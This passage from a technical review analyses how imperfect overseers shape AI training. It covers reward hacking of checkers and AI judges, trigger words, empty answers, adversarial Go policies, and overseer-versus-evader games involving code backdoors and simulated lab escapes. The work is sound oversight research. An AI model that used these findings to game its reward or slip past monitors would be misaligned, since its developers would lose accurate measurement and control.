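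Rad, Filom and colleagues (2026), in *Rate or Fate?*, worked out what this difference means for training. They analysed GRPO, a form of reinforcement learning that compares several answers to the same prompt and reinforces those that score above the group's average. Let p be the share of bad answers to a prompt, η the learning rate and σ the standard deviation of the rewards. In their simplified model, p changes at the rate

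dp/dt = −η · (t − u)/σ · p²(1 − p)²

(The t in dp/dt is time.) If t − u is positive, bad answers die out, if it is zero, nothing changes on average, and if it is negative, bad answers take over. In small-scale training runs on programming tasks with artificial errors in the rewards, Rad and colleagues found that the switch from dying out to taking over happened where the model predicts.

Under the hard-core limit, this equation implies that learning slows down but doesn't reverse. With ε at 0.1 and an overseer that accepts half of the items, the best possible verdicts in the region have t = 0.6 and u = 0.4. When half of the answers are bad, training on these verdicts removes the bad answers one-fifth as fast as training on perfect verdicts. With ε at 0.01, it removes them one-fiftieth as fast. If the class contains the opposite of every overseer, t − u also can't fall much below zero, so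 strong anti-learning across the whole region is impossible.

An overseer can have a hard-core region without accepting anything unacceptable in it. If it rejects everything in the region, it is right half the time. With ε at 0.1, the limit on its accuracy there is 60%, which it can reach by accepting 20% of the acceptable items and none of the unacceptable ones. A careful overseer could therefore have a large hard-core region that a policy cannot exploit.

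### Approval from one fixed overseer

The calculation above averages over the region, but a policy trained against one overseer can respond to individual items, and a fixed overseer either always accepts or always rejects a given item. Rad and colleagues instead assume that every bad answer has the same chance of being accepted, as in the noise view.

Suppose that at the start of training, 20% of a policy's answers to some prompt are correct, 30% contain a flaw that the overseer always misses, and 50% contain one that it always catches. The overseer accepts all correct answers and 37.5% of the bad ones, so t − u is 0.625. If the overseer's errors were random, training would remove all bad answers. Because they are fixed, training removes only the answers with the flaw that the overseer catches. Answers with the missed flaw remain because they earn the same reward as correct ones.

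The policy's starting point determines which of the two eventually dominates. Rad and colleagues found that when several correct answers earn equal rewards, the one that was most common at the start eventually dominates. Their equations include rewards but not correctness, so the same should hold for a wrong answer that the overseer always accepts. In the example, the missed flaw is more common at the start, so it would eventually dominate. The findings of *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* (2026) match this only in part. False acceptances by a weak but informative test suite were concentrated on predictable tasks, but they did not multiply.

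With a divergence penalty, we can calculate the policy that best trades off approval against the penalty from the starting policy. We multiply the probability of each output the overseer accepts by e^β, where β is larger when the penalty is weaker, and then rescale all the probabilities to add up to 1. Every accepted output's probability grows by the same factor, whether or not the overseer was right to accept it. So in the example, the correct answers and those with the missed flaw would keep their ratio of two to three, however weak the penalty.

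So false acceptances don't attract a policy more strongly than true ones. They matter most when honest success is rare. Let h be the share of starting outputs that are acceptable and accepted, and e the share that are false acceptances. As the penalty weakens, the share of bad outputs approaches

e / (h + e)

With e at 1%, this is about 2% if half of the starting outputs succeed honestly, 50% if one in a hundred does, and 91% if one in a thousand does. The same formula gives the share of bad answers among those that pass an accept-or-reject filter. On tasks that the policy can rarely do properly, most of the answers the overseer approves can therefore be bad, even when false acceptances are rare.

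These calculations don't depend on the blind spot being a hard-core region. A policy trained against one overseer can exploit a blind spot that only that overseer has just as well. If the blind spot is a hard-core region, another overseer from the same class will also be near chance there, but it may catch flaws that the first one misses.

### Low error and high regret

A reward model gives graded scores, so an output it scores wrongly can get a higher score than honest work. Researchers measure the damage as regret, which is how much less true reward a policy gets than the best available policy. Fluri and co-authors proved in 2024 that a low average error in a reward model does not guarantee low regret.

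Suppose that one kind of useless output, with a true reward of 0, makes up 0.9% of the data on which developers test a reward model, and that the best outputs have a true reward of 1. The reward model gives the useless outputs a score of 1.1 and scores everything else correctly. Its average error on the test data is 0.009 × 1.1, or just under 1%. But a policy that maximizes the score produces only the useless outputs, so it gets a true reward of 0 instead of 1.

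The construction requires a bad policy whose outputs make up less of the test data than the permitted error, a reward model that happens to be wrong on those outputs, and training that comes close to maximizing the reward model's score. If every possible output has some minimum probability in the data, a small enough average error rules out high regret, because no output's error can exceed the average error divided by that minimum. For text, most possible answers have a tiny probability, so the average error would have to be far below anything developers could measure.

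Huang, Block and colleagues (2025), in *Is Best-of-N the Best of Them?*, put a number on the possible loss. They consider one prompt, a base policy and a reward model whose average squared error on the base policy's answers is ε²ᵣ. The coverage of a comparison policy is the average, over its own answers, of how many times likelier it makes each answer than the base policy does. A policy confined to a region of density 2% has coverage 50. For any method of choosing an answer, and any attainable coverage C of at least 16, there are true rewards and a reward model with this error for which some policy of coverage at most C does better by at least

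(1/4) √(C · ε²ᵣ)

If rewards are 0 or 1 and the overseer is wrong about 1% of answers, the squared error is 0.01. For C = 50, the method then loses at least 0.18 in the worst case.

The theorem covers every method that relies only on the base policy and the scores, including cautious ones. A cautious method may do poorly because it avoids unfamiliar answers that are good, rather than because it falls into a blind spot. Huang and colleagues also proved that best-of-N sampling can get worse as N grows, since a larger search turns up more answers whose scores are too high. They propose a more cautious selection rule that avoids this decline, but no rule can beat the lower bound.

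An upper limit comes from *How to post-train on a surrogate* (2026), for policies trained to their optimum under a divergence penalty. If they train on a flawed reward instead of the true one, their loss, counted in true reward minus the penalty, is at most

(β/2) · K · V

Here V is the variance of the reward error on the distribution used to measure it, and K is the largest ratio of any output's probability under the policy to its probability under that distribution. K must hold for every mixture of the true and flawed rewards, not just for the flawed reward. For accept-or-reject verdicts with a failure rate of 1%, V is at most 0.01.

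K again depends on honest success. If developers measure the error on the starting policy's own outputs, K is at most 1/h, because the policy spreads its probability over at least the outputs that are both acceptable and accepted. With β at 5 and a 1% failure rate, the loss is at most 0.05 if half of the starting outputs are in that group, and at most 2.5 if only one in a hundred is. Rewards range from 0 to 1, so the bound guarantees nothing for tasks that hard.

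## Whether trained policies find such regions in practice

The theory leaves open whether ordinary training leads a policy into an overseer's blind spot. Researchers usually test this by training a policy against an imperfect judge and scoring its outputs with a better one. If the two scores diverge, the policy has moved towards outputs that the first judge gets wrong. But a hard-core set requires that other judges of the same kind get them wrong too, so researchers would also have to test the outputs on judges that the policy never trained against.

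### Reward models

In the best-known experiment, from 2022, Leo Gao, John Schulman and Jacob Hilton used a fixed "gold" reward model in place of human annotators and optimized policies against imperfect copies of it. According to *Revisiting scaling laws for reward optimization* (2026), the gold score rose roughly with the square root of the policy's divergence from its starting point, and then declined. Before the decline, doubling an improvement therefore took about four times the divergence.

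The curve doesn't show where the errors are. A policy might get worse because it enters a compact region that the reward model misjudges, or because the reward model gradually becomes less accurate as outputs grow less familiar. Comparing each copy with the gold model also can't show whether a second copy would have made the same mistakes.

The decline is also not inevitable. *Optimizing the Score, Losing Sight of the Task* (2026) gives the example of a reward model that adds the same constant to every true reward. All its scores are wrong, but it ranks outputs correctly, so using it to pick the best of N answers does no harm. The paper also cites a 2025 analysis by Khalaf and co-authors, in which true quality can improve steadily, fall from the start, fall and then recover, or follow the familiar rise and fall. The outcome depends on how the errors relate to the outputs that optimization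 favours.

The survey *Reward Hacking in the Era of Large Models* (2026) reports the same decline when developers train directly on people's preferences, without a separate reward model. Retraining a reward model on new human feedback slows the decline, but each round helps less than the one before. This could mean that every repair leaves other errors to find, or that less error remains.

Much of the recent evidence comes from a different kind of training, in which an automatic checker compares each answer with a reference answer or runs it against tests. *Checking the Checkers* (Gupta and Joshi, 2026) surveyed 58 studies of errors in such checkers. Of the 46 studies that trained a policy, 44 used a model from the Qwen family, and few trained one with more than 32 billion parameters. These studies' results may not carry over to the largest models.

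### Random errors and the threshold

Rad and colleagues confirmed their threshold, where a checker's true-acceptance rate t equals its false-acceptance rate u, by training Qwen2.5-3B, a small model, to write Python programs. Accuracy on tasks outside the training set also rose when t exceeded u and fell when t was below u.

The model's score depended on the type of error as well as on t − u. Gupta and Joshi report that, with t − u at 0.3, the model scored 16.0 when most errors were false rejections and 14.6 when most were false acceptances. With correct verdicts it scored 20.8.

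Some models learn well even close to the threshold. In another experiment from the survey, Lv and co-authors reversed the rewards on 40% of the questions, which makes t − u equal to 0.2 on average. Qwen2.5-7B still improved from 4.8% to 72.0% on MATH-500, a set of 500 mathematics problems, compared with 75.9% when all rewards were correct. With rewards reversed on half of the questions, it learned nothing, as the theory predicts. But Llama-3.1-8B collapsed with rewards reversed on only 30%, where t − u is 0.4, so a positive difference doesn't always prevent collapse.

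In the 40% result, the judge rewarded wrong answers and penalized right ones on the affected questions, so its errors were concentrated, as they would be in a blind spot. But those questions had no common feature for the policy to learn, and what it learned from the other 60% carried over to them. This suggests that a blind spot the policy cannot recognize may do little more harm than scattered errors, at least when the same skill solves the questions inside and outside it.

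*An Imperfect Verifier is Good Enough* (2026) reports a grid of runs with different rates of random error. The best score during a run was 0.892 with 5% false acceptances and 5% false rejections, and 0.869 with 30% of each. With 50% of each, the verdicts contain no information about correctness, but the best score was still 0.781. So much of the score cannot have come from the verdicts. The runs used a single random seed, so small differences between them mean little.

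Real checkers can be far above the threshold on average. *Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable yet Noisy Rewards under Imperfect Verifiers* (2025) notes that AI judges tend to accept wrong answers, while rule-based checkers tend to reject right ones. For MATH-500, Gupta and Joshi quote a false-acceptance rate of 33.6% and a false-rejection rate of 16.2% for an AI judge, and rates of 0% and 10.4% for a rule-based checker. So t − u is about 0.50 for the judge and 0.90 for the rule-based checker. But either could still have t equal to u on one kind of output, and a policy might learn to produce that kind.

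### Errors with a pattern

Egashira, Vero and colleagues (2026) deliberately built checkers with such weaknesses in *Delay, Plateau, or Collapse*. The task was to add and subtract several decimal numbers, and a program can check the answers exactly. They added one type of error at a time to this program and trained two models against it for 500 steps. Before training, Qwen3-1.7B answered 21% of questions correctly and OLMo3-7B answered 16%. The table gives both models' accuracy on 500 new questions after training.

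| Error added to the checker | Qwen3-1.7B | OLMo3-7B |
|---|---|---|
| None | 85.6% | 93.5% |
| Accepts half of all wrong answers, at random | 82.2% | 87.4% |
| Rejects half of all right answers, at random | 84.1% | 80.0% |
| Rejects right answers in one common format | 85.2% | 93.0% |
| Accepts answers within 10% of the right one | 69.2% | 54.3% |
| Accepts any answer containing "Certainly" | 64.3% | 54.3% |
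| Accepts any answer containing "python" | 0.6% | 2.0% |

Accepting half of all wrong answers at random lowered performance by only three to six percentage points. Accepting every answer that contained "python" left both models almost unable to do the task, even though few outputs triggered this error at the start of training.

The two trigger words had different effects because the policies wrote different kinds of answers around them. With "Certainly", they put the word at the start and then mostly reasoned correctly. With "python", they wrote something that looked like Python code and then gave an arbitrary number as its result.

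Egashira and colleagues measure this difference with what they call conditional advantage. For each output that contains a trigger, they take its true reward, subtract the average true reward for the same question, and divide by the standard deviation. The conditional advantage is the average of these values. A negative value means that outputs with the trigger tend to be worse than the model's other outputs.

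They then trained a separate model for each of about 60 three-word triggers. Triggers that were common at the start and had a negative conditional advantage led to collapse. Common triggers with a positive advantage led to a plateau, where the model stopped improving too early. Rare triggers with a negative advantage tended to disappear during training. For example, "reason step by" occurred in 12.8% of the initial outputs and had an advantage of −0.13. The model trained with it ended up repeating its instructions and earned a true reward of 0.02. "Let me verify" had nearly the same advantage, −0.14, but occurred in only 5.9% of outputs, and that model reached a true reward of 0.89, about as high as with a correct checker.

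The starting frequencies in these two runs differed by a factor of two, and one run was ruined while the other showed no visible effect, though this compares only two runs. The starting model also matters because it affects this frequency. The developers' instruction-tuned version of Qwen2.5-1.5B never wrote "python" during the experiment, so that error did it no harm.

One variation resembles the concentrated overseer that flips a fresh coin each time. When a wrong answer containing "python" was accepted only half the time, the policy did not exploit the error and learned almost as well as with a correct checker. This fits the earlier calculation that exploiting a coin-flip region raises reward only for a policy whose honest attempts succeed less than half the time. The models started below that success rate but presumably rose above it before the habit could form. At an acceptance rate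 of 80%, Qwen's true score first fell, then began to recover after about 100 steps. A region where the overseer guesses afresh each time therefore seems much less dangerous than one where it reliably accepts bad work.

Another variation shows why we cannot rank overseers by their failure rates. Egashira and colleagues changed the checker that accepted nearly correct answers to accept only those on one side of the right answer. The new checker made fewer errors at the start, but models trained with it turned out worse, probably because it taught them to miss consistently in one direction.

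Using an exact checker at every tenth step largely removed the plateaus, but preventing collapse required one at every second step. Even then, the policy usually kept producing the trigger alongside correct reasoning.

These experiments show that training can find and exploit a pattern of errors. But each pattern is specific to one checker and has a very short description, so none of these regions is a hard-core set.

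### Errors in existing tests

Errors that researchers plant may be easier to exploit than naturally occurring ones. *When the Reward Suite Is Leaky* therefore used MBPP, a public set of programming tasks whose tests accept some wrong programs. It trained copies of one small model on 250 tasks for 400 steps, rewarding some for passing the original tests (about three per task) and others for passing a different set (about 105 per task).

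Samples from the untrained model had exposed 77 tasks whose original tests were too weak. On those tasks, 45.9% of the programs that earned reward during training failed the larger set of tests, compared with 2.1% on the other tasks. The errors were thus highly concentrated, and an audit requiring little effort could predict where. A later review found that roughly half of these apparent false acceptances were in fact wrong programs. Most of the others had failed for reasons such as faulty extra tests.

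But training did not increase the share of false acceptances. On new tasks, the models trained with the weak tests finished only 0.20 percentage points behind the others. The untrained models already wrote the same kinds of wrong program, so the weak tests rewarded existing mistakes without introducing new ones. This agrees with the approval calculation in the previous section, because a false acceptance and a true one earn the same reward. The models had only 1 to 1.5 billion parameters, so a more capable policy might still learn to aim for the weak tasks.

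These failures were specific to one judge, since the larger set of tests exposed them. An exploratory follow-up hints at errors that are harder for others to catch. Two frontier models judged programs that had wrongly passed the tests, and even the best judge did much worse on the frontier models' own wrong programs than on a weaker model's.

Mathematics checkers provide clearer evidence against a shared region. *Where the Verifier Fails* (2026) describes how to find their errors without a human judge by rewriting correct answers in equivalent forms, so that any rejection must be a mistake. Gupta and Joshi report an audit of this kind in which four configurations of common checkers accepted between 53.8% and 95.2% of the same rewrites. Two configurations of a single software library disagreed on 49.9% of them. One of the two was right in each of those cases, so many of these errors come from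 a checker's settings rather than the difficulty of the task.

Training sometimes finds a natural weakness. Helff and co-authors (also covered in the survey) trained a model on logic problems that asked for a general rule. The checker tested only whether the answer gave each example the right label, so the model learned to list the labels instead of finding a rule. Its measured and true rewards began to diverge after about 250 steps. A checker that also tested answers on logically equivalent versions of the problem kept the gap near zero, so this weakness too was specific to one checker.

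Shortcuts can also make measurements of AI systems unreliable. In June 2026, METR, an organization that tests what AI models can do, found that it could not interpret one model's score because of cheating.

A judge may instead make the same mistakes as the policy. Zhu and Kang replaced reference answers with wrong answers the model had given. Gupta and Joshi report that this lowered average accuracy on five mathematics benchmarks by 1.5 points when 10% of the references were wrong and by 9.8 points when all of them were. The policy could not produce these errors at will, and its accuracy declined gradually instead of collapsing.

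### Policies trained against AI judges

AI judges give a policy more to exploit than fixed rules do. Gupta and Joshi describe work by Zhao and co-authors in which some judges approved an answer that was only a colon, or only a stock phrase that usually comes before an argument. When Zhao and co-authors trained a policy against one such judge, 94% of the policy's outputs became the words "Thought Process:".

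Some judges share this weakness, while others hardly have it. Averaged over a set of such empty answers, Llama-3-70B wrongly accepted 80.6%, Qwen2.5-72B 66.8%, GPT-4o 14.6% and OpenAI's o1 6.0%. A simple filter could reject every answer that contains only a stock phrase. Judges can fail together because they learned similar habits, even when no limit on computation forces them to.

A policy doesn't always find an existing weakness. Li and co-authors ran the same training ten times against one judge. Five runs collapsed, mostly into empty answers, and became stuck there within about 170 steps. They then retrained the judge on short strings that had fooled it, which prevented all eight collapses they had seen across two datasets. But a new search still found strings of the same type that the retrained judges accepted between 8.75% and 31% of the time.

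The judge with the higher average accuracy can even be the worse choice for training. In a study of mathematics checkers, Yuzhen Huang and co-authors found that AI judges were more accurate than rules on a fixed set of answers, but that policies trained against them could exploit them more easily. One judge that wrote out its assessment was accurate until the policy learned to exploit it. A judge that only output a classification did not fail in the same way, so the failure again depended on the judge.

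Another experiment in the survey gives the strongest sign of a shared failure. Policies exploited judges of every size that gave verdicts without reasoning first. When the training judge did reason first, the policy learned outputs that also fooled the "gold" judge the researchers used to evaluate it. Those outputs won 89.6% of comparisons on the creative-writing part of a standard benchmark. A shared blind spot would produce this kind of transfer. But two judges are a small sample of a class. Creative writing also has no exact answer, so it is hard to be sure how many of the wins were undeserved.

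Another experiment measured a judge's errors during the policy's training. The judge scored medical answers against a rubric, a list of criteria that a good answer should meet. With a weak judge, the share of newly credited criteria that were credited wrongly grew from 39% to 65%. A stronger judge showed no such trend. But judges that didn't use the rubric still preferred the untrained model's answers on 78.4% of prompts. Judges that follow the same rubric all miss whatever it leaves out, however much computation they have. This shared blind spot has a different cause from the one in the lemma, and a better rubric could remove it.

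### Weaknesses in Go programs

Go offers a cleaner test because nobody planted the errors and the rules settle who has won. A Go program is also a judge of sorts, because it estimates its chance of winning from each position. In *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs*, Wang, Gleave and colleagues (2022) trained opponents against a fixed copy of KataGo, the strongest publicly available Go program. One opponent, trained with about 14% of the computation used to train KataGo, won 97.3% of 1,000 games. KataGo was searching 4,096 positions per move, enough to play much better than any human. The same opponent lost to human amateurs.

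For most of such a game, KataGo typically estimated its chance of winning at above 99%, and that estimate fell only when it was about to lose. In the terms used earlier, this is a hidden error rather than open doubt, because the program's confidence gave no warning. More computation helped only partly. When KataGo searched ten million positions per move, which takes over an hour on high-end consumer hardware, it still lost 72% of 50 games.

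Repairs stopped particular opponents but did not eliminate the region. Wang and colleagues first found a different weakness, which a hand-written rule removed completely. They then found the one described above through further training. KataGo's developers responded by starting 0.08% of its training games from positions typical of the attack. The original opponent then won none of 50 games against a version from May 2023. After further training, which used about half as much computation as before, it won 47% of 400 games against the same version, even though that version was using more search.

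Tseng, McLean and colleagues (2024), in *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?*, tested three defences:

- KataGo's developers continued their retraining. A new opponent still won 56% of games against the version from May 2024, even when KataGo searched 65,536 positions per move.
- Tseng and colleagues alternated between training an attacker and a defender for nine rounds. The last attacker won 42% of games against the final defender at the same amount of search. A separately trained attacker, using less than 5% of the defender's computation, won 81% at 512 positions per move but only 4% at 4,096.
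- They replaced KataGo's convolutional network with a vision transformer, a different type of neural network. The new program lost 78% of games to an attacker trained against it.

The second defence did make attacks harder, and Tseng and colleagues think that training against a large enough collection of attacks might eventually work. Finding new attacks took 18 times as much computation as defending against them.

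Among the systems considered here, the Go programs have the best-documented shared failure. Wang's opponent won 6.1% of games against Leela Zero and 3.5% against ELF OpenGo without training against either. Those rates are low, but remarkable for a player that loses to amateurs. A Go expert on the team learned the method from game records and used it to beat KataGo and Leela Zero, and other people have since used it to beat more programs. Because the transformer had the same weakness, Tseng and colleagues suspect the cause is the programs' shared method of learning by playing against themselves.

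Even so, the region is not a hard-core set for networks of KataGo's size. In the nine-round experiment, each retrained defender could usually beat the attackers it had trained against, so a network of that size can evaluate the positions those attackers reach. The results support the weaker claim that every network in these tests had a blind spot that an attacker could be trained to find, and that repairing it left another nearby.

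The Go weakness must also come up much less often in ordinary games than a hard-core region would, because many people had used KataGo since 2019, apparently without noticing the problem. A region of density 2% would have come up often. Training can therefore find regions much smaller than those we can derive from a failure rate using the lemma, and a test on ordinary games would probably have missed this one.

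### More capable policies

A policy can also cause an overseer to make more errors just by becoming more capable, without training against that overseer. Gupta and Joshi describe an AI judge that assessed answers without a reference answer. The share of wrong answers it rejected fell from 68% to 17% as the model writing them became stronger. A single failure rate would have hidden both this decline and the concentration of the judge's false rejections on difficult questions. It rejected 49.0% of the right answers in the hardest quarter of questions, but only 0.6% in the easiest.

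Engels and colleagues measured the effect of such a gap with four games between an overseer, the "Guard", and a model trying to get past it, the "Houdini". They gave the models written instructions for each role but did not train them to play it. From the results they estimated Elo ratings, the scores that chess organizations use to predict who will win. If a Guard and a Houdini have ratings E_G and E_H in a game, the Guard's chance of winning is

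1 / (1 + 10^((E_H − E_G)/400))

A Guard rated 400 points lower than its opponent would therefore win about 9% of the time. But a gap in general ability doesn't necessarily produce the same gap in each game, so Engels and colleagues fitted a separate curve for each role. In debate, for example, judges with more general ability did better, while the debaters' general ability made little difference.

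They then used the curves to estimate the chance that nested oversight would succeed across a 400-point gap in general ability, if developers chose the best number of intermediate steps. The estimates were 51.7% for debate, 13.5% for Mafia (a party game about detecting a hidden enemy), 10.0% for finding backdoors in code and 9.4% for a simulated escape from a laboratory. These are projections from simple games. In the escape game, a third model determined the outcome, so a Houdini only had to describe a convincing plan.

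The backdoor game comes closest to the problem of concentrated error. The Houdini had to write a program that passed the normal tests, gave a wrong output on an input of its choice, and did not look suspicious to the Guard. More capable Houdinis won more often, but only because more of their backdoors worked. Their working backdoors were no harder to detect than those of weaker Houdinis, so their advantage did not come from knowing where the Guards were weak.

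All but three of the Guards missed a backdoor written by a version of ChatGPT. This is an example of most judges in a group getting the same item wrong, but Engels and colleagues presented this backdoor because it was unusually successful. The win rates are averages over many programs, so they cannot show whether the Guards usually missed the same backdoors.

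## What repeating the same judgement can and cannot do

Developers can try to repair an unreliable overseer by running it several times on the same item and taking the majority verdict. This needs no new model and no true labels. Whether it works depends on p(x), the overseer's chance of error on item x, which developers can't infer from the average failure rate.

### One item, many runs

Take a single item, let q be the value of p(x) there, and suppose that k runs err independently of each other, with k odd. The majority is wrong if more than half of the runs are wrong, which has probability

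Pₖ = Σ C(k, j) qʲ (1 − q)ᵏ⁻ʲ

where the sum covers every j from (k + 1)/2 to k, and C(k, j) is the number of ways to choose j runs out of k. For three runs this comes to 3q² − 2q³.

Two extra runs can change the majority only if the first k runs split by a single vote. If the wrong side led by one, both new verdicts must be right to overturn it, and if the right side led by one, both must be wrong. Subtracting the first probability from the second gives

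Pₖ₊₂ − Pₖ = C(k, m) · (q(1 − q))ᵐ · (2q − 1), with m = (k + 1)/2

For q strictly between 0 and 1, every factor except the last is positive, so the sign depends only on whether q is above or below 1/2. If q is below 1/2, each extra pair of runs lowers the majority's error, which tends to 0 because the share of wrong verdicts approaches q. If q equals 1/2, extra pairs leave the error unchanged. If q is above 1/2, each extra pair raises the error, which tends to 1.

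The error can fall very slowly with more runs when q is near one half. At q = 1%, three runs lower the error to 0.03%. At q = 40%, three runs lower it only to 35%, and reaching 1% takes about 130 runs. At q = 49%, reaching 1% takes about 13,500 runs.

Repeating a judgement can sometimes correct an overseer's errors in a hard-core region. With ε at 0.1, the lemma allows an overseer in the class to be wrong 40% of the time on every item there, with fresh randomness on each run. A majority vote over 130 runs would then be right 99% of the time. This doesn't contradict the lemma, because the vote uses 130 times as much computation as one run and may fall outside the class.

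### The same average with different limits

The table compares three overseers. The first errs with probability 1.98% on every item. The second has the same average error rate, but it errs with probability 1% outside a region containing 2% of the items, and inside that region it makes each judgement by a fresh coin flip. The third is like the second, except that it errs with probability 60% in the region.

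| Runs per item | 1.98% on every item | 50% on the region, 1% elsewhere | 60% on the region, 1% elsewhere |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1.98% | 1.98% | 2.18% |
| 3 | 0.12% | 1.03% | 1.33% |
| 5 | 0.008% | 1.00% | 1.37% |
| 11 | under 0.001% | 1.00% | 1.51% |
| 101 | under 0.001% | 1.00% | 1.96% |
| Limit | 0% | 1% | 2% |

For the second overseer, three runs remove nearly all the errors outside the region and none of those inside it, so the failure rate never drops below 1%. For the third, the failure rate is lowest at three runs and then climbs towards 2%, because the vote turns a 60% chance of error into near certainty. A developer who tried only one and three runs would see the failure rate fall by more than a third and might conclude that more runs would help.

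An overseer that is always wrong on half of the region's items and always right on the other half would have the same column in the table as the second overseer, because repeating its judgement on an item would give the same verdict every time.

In general, with runs that are independent on each item, the failure rate of the majority tends to

Pr[p(x) > 1/2] + ½ Pr[p(x) = 1/2]

*Odds Law* (2026) proves a more general version for voters whose votes are independent given a shared factor. As the number of voters grows, the majority's error rate approaches the probability that this factor pushes the voters' accuracy below one half. If it never does, the majority still converges on the truth, but more slowly. When one overseer judges the same item repeatedly, the shared factor is the item.

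Researchers often summarize dependence between votes with a correlation. For repeated runs, the correlation between the errors of two runs on a random item is

ρ = Var[p(x)] / (δ(1 − δ))

ρ is 0 if p(x) is the same everywhere and 1 if every error recurs on every run. ρ alone doesn't show how much voting can help. The overseer with the fresh coin has a ρ of about 0.24 and the one with fixed mistakes has 0.50, yet voting gives them the same failure rates. An overseer that errs 40% of the time on 5% of items and never elsewhere has a ρ between the two, 0.39, and enough repetition would remove all its errors.

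Repeated runs disagree on items in the coin-flip region only if the overseer flips a fresh coin on each run. In that case, five runs give split verdicts on 15 out of 16 items in the region, compared with about 5% of the items outside it. If developers sent every split item to a perfect judge, they would send 6.7% of all items, and the failure rate would fall to about 0.06%. If the overseer's mistakes were fixed instead, developers would send almost as many items, but none from the region, and the failure rate would stay at 1%.

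A stricter voting rule also helps only when the overseer flips a fresh coin on each run, because an unacceptable item that it always accepts will pass any vote. With fresh coins, if developers accept an item only when all five runs accept it, an unacceptable item in the coin-flip region gets through once in 32 times instead of half the time. But the rule also rejects 31 out of 32 acceptable items in the region and about 5% of the acceptable items elsewhere.

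### Christiano's three agents

Christiano's proposal for reliability amplification adapts this kind of vote to agents that choose actions, where many choices may be acceptable. The scheme draws three agents from the same unreliable source and lets them talk. Each agent then proposes an action and votes for every proposal it approves of. The scheme picks at random among the proposals with the most votes.

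Suppose that each agent is bad with probability ε, independently of the others. The probability that at least two of the three are bad is 3ε² − 2ε³, or 0.03% when ε is 1%. Christiano accepts that the scheme fails in this case. The probability that exactly one is bad is 2.9%, and the scheme's benefit depends on what happens in that case. If the scheme picked one of the three proposals at random, the overall failure rate would still be 1%. If the two good agents could always outvote the bad one, it would fall to 0.03%. This is the reduction from ε to O(ε²) that Christiano hoped for as the best case.

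He expected a smaller improvement in general, perhaps by a constant factor, and suggested repeating the procedure to accumulate small gains. The number of rounds needed depends heavily on how well good agents recognize each other's proposals. If a lone bad agent wins 10% of the time, one round cuts the failure rate from 1% to about 0.32%. If it wins 30% of the time, one round removes only about a tenth of the failures, and getting from 1% to below 0.1% would take 24 rounds. If each round replaces every agent with a group of three, 24 rounds would require about 282 billion agents.

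Christiano set out several conditions for voting to make agents more reliable. The good agents must be able to agree on an answer. In his example, a question has 99 good answers and one bad one, and each agent picks at random. If the good agents can't recognize each other's answers as good, no vote can push the failure rate below 1%. The agents must also have roughly equal abilities. In a group of three, a bad agent that is much cleverer than the others might not get its own proposal chosen, but it could sway the choice between the other two proposals towards a failure too subtle for the other agents to notice. If each agent has a small probability ε of being bad, the chance that at least one of the three is bad is about 3ε, so the vote could be less reliable than a single agent.

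Plans with many steps are also a problem, because three good agents may have three different plans. Choosing one agent's first action then commits the group to a plan that only that agent understands, and if that agent fails later, the others can't take over. Christiano therefore wanted the agents to develop a shared plan that each of them could continue. The discussion also leaves each agent less time to think about the action itself.

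The vote has to offset the failures that iterated amplification adds. In the earlier example, where ten calls must all succeed, a 1% failure rate per call became 9.6% for the chain. A best-case vote on every call would reduce the chain's failure rate to 0.3%, below the 1% rate of a single call, so developers could repeat the cycle and keep improving. If a vote only cut failures to a third, one round would not offset a tenfold increase, but two rounds roughly would.

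These figures assume that the overseer is equally likely to err on every question. If instead, 2% of the time, all ten subquestions are ones on which the overseer does no better than a coin flip, the chain still fails about 2% of the time, even with three votes on each subquestion. Christiano left such inputs to security amplification.

One researcher later ran a tiny version of the 2018 amplification system on easy tasks, with an overseer that sometimes failed. The trained model became more reliable than its overseer, but the researcher thought such small runs offered few other insights.

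### Repeated calls to one language model

Chen, Davis and colleagues (2024), in *Are More LM Calls All You Need?*, tested repetition on GPT-3.5, now an old model. They asked it multiple-choice questions about school physics, common misconceptions, graduate-level science and the truth of public claims, and took the most common answer over many calls. On the physics questions, accuracy first rose with the number of calls and then fell. When they separated the questions by difficulty, more calls steadily improved accuracy on easy questions and steadily reduced it on hard ones, meaning those where the model is more likely to give some particular wrong answer than the right one.

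For questions with two possible answers, they also worked out the best number of calls. Let a share α of questions be easy, with a chance p₁ above 1/2 of a right answer, and let the rest be hard, with a chance p₂ below 1/2. If p₁ + p₂ is above 1 and voting helps at first, accuracy peaks at about

K = 2 ln[ (α/(1 − α)) · (2p₁ − 1)/(1 − 2p₂) ] / ln[ p₂(1 − p₂) / (p₁(1 − p₁)) ]

This is the point where the gain on easy questions from two more calls no longer outweighs the loss on hard ones, and one can derive it from the formula for Pₖ₊₂ − Pₖ. For the overseer in the table with a 60% error rate in its region, K is 3.4, which agrees with the minimum at three runs. (The paper's theorem, as printed, predicts steady improvement for these numbers. That can't be right, because three calls give an accuracy of 98.7% and the limit is 98%.)

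Chen and colleagues could estimate the best number of calls from a small sample of questions with known answers. Using that number avoids the decline but doesn't solve the hard questions.

For AI judges, the gain from repetition is often close to zero. *When the Judge Changes, So Does the Measurement* (Yang, Hou and Yang, 2026) sampled the same judge several times on each item, at a temperature high enough for its verdicts to vary. On LLMBar, a set of 419 comparisons designed to mislead judges, the error correlation ρ was between 0.94 and 0.97 for Qwen3 models and between 0.66 and 0.71 for MiniMax models. The smallest Qwen3 model was right on 46.3% of comparisons with one run, 47.5% with three and 48.2% with five, a total gain of about eight comparisons. Yang and colleagues conclude that majority voting is "not a generic reliability amplifier" for such judges.

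Predictions from a formula that treats runs as independent differed from the observed accuracy of these votes by a median of 7.8 percentage points on LLMBar and 9.3 on a second dataset. When the formula instead let p(x) vary between items, with the spread set by the measured ρ, the median differences fell to 0.8 and 0.4 points. This supports modelling the overseer's chance of error as varying greatly between items, and as close to 0 or 1 for most of them.

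Li and Hai (2026) found the same pattern on a larger scale in *State-dependent error correlations shape voting thresholds in committees of AI agents*. They collected 174,384 accept-or-reject verdicts from 28 language models on four tasks: checking claims against evidence, marking mathematical solutions, reviewing short programs and telling true answers from common misconceptions. Each model judged every item three times with random sampling. The three runs behaved almost like copies of one another, and taking the majority verdict of the three reduced the average loss, which combines false acceptances and false rejections, by only 0.001.

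*Decomposing Wrong-Consensus Agreement in LLM Self-Consistency* (2026) looked at whether runs influence one another in a way that the item doesn't explain, using cases where repeated samples agree on a wrong answer to a difficult mathematics or science question. For open-weight models, whose parameters anyone can download, a stable preference for a particular wrong answer on each question accounted for essentially all of the agreement. So for these models it seems reasonable to assume independent runs with a fixed p(x), and the vote fails because p(x) is large. The analysis doesn't show where the preferences come from.

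### Votes among different models

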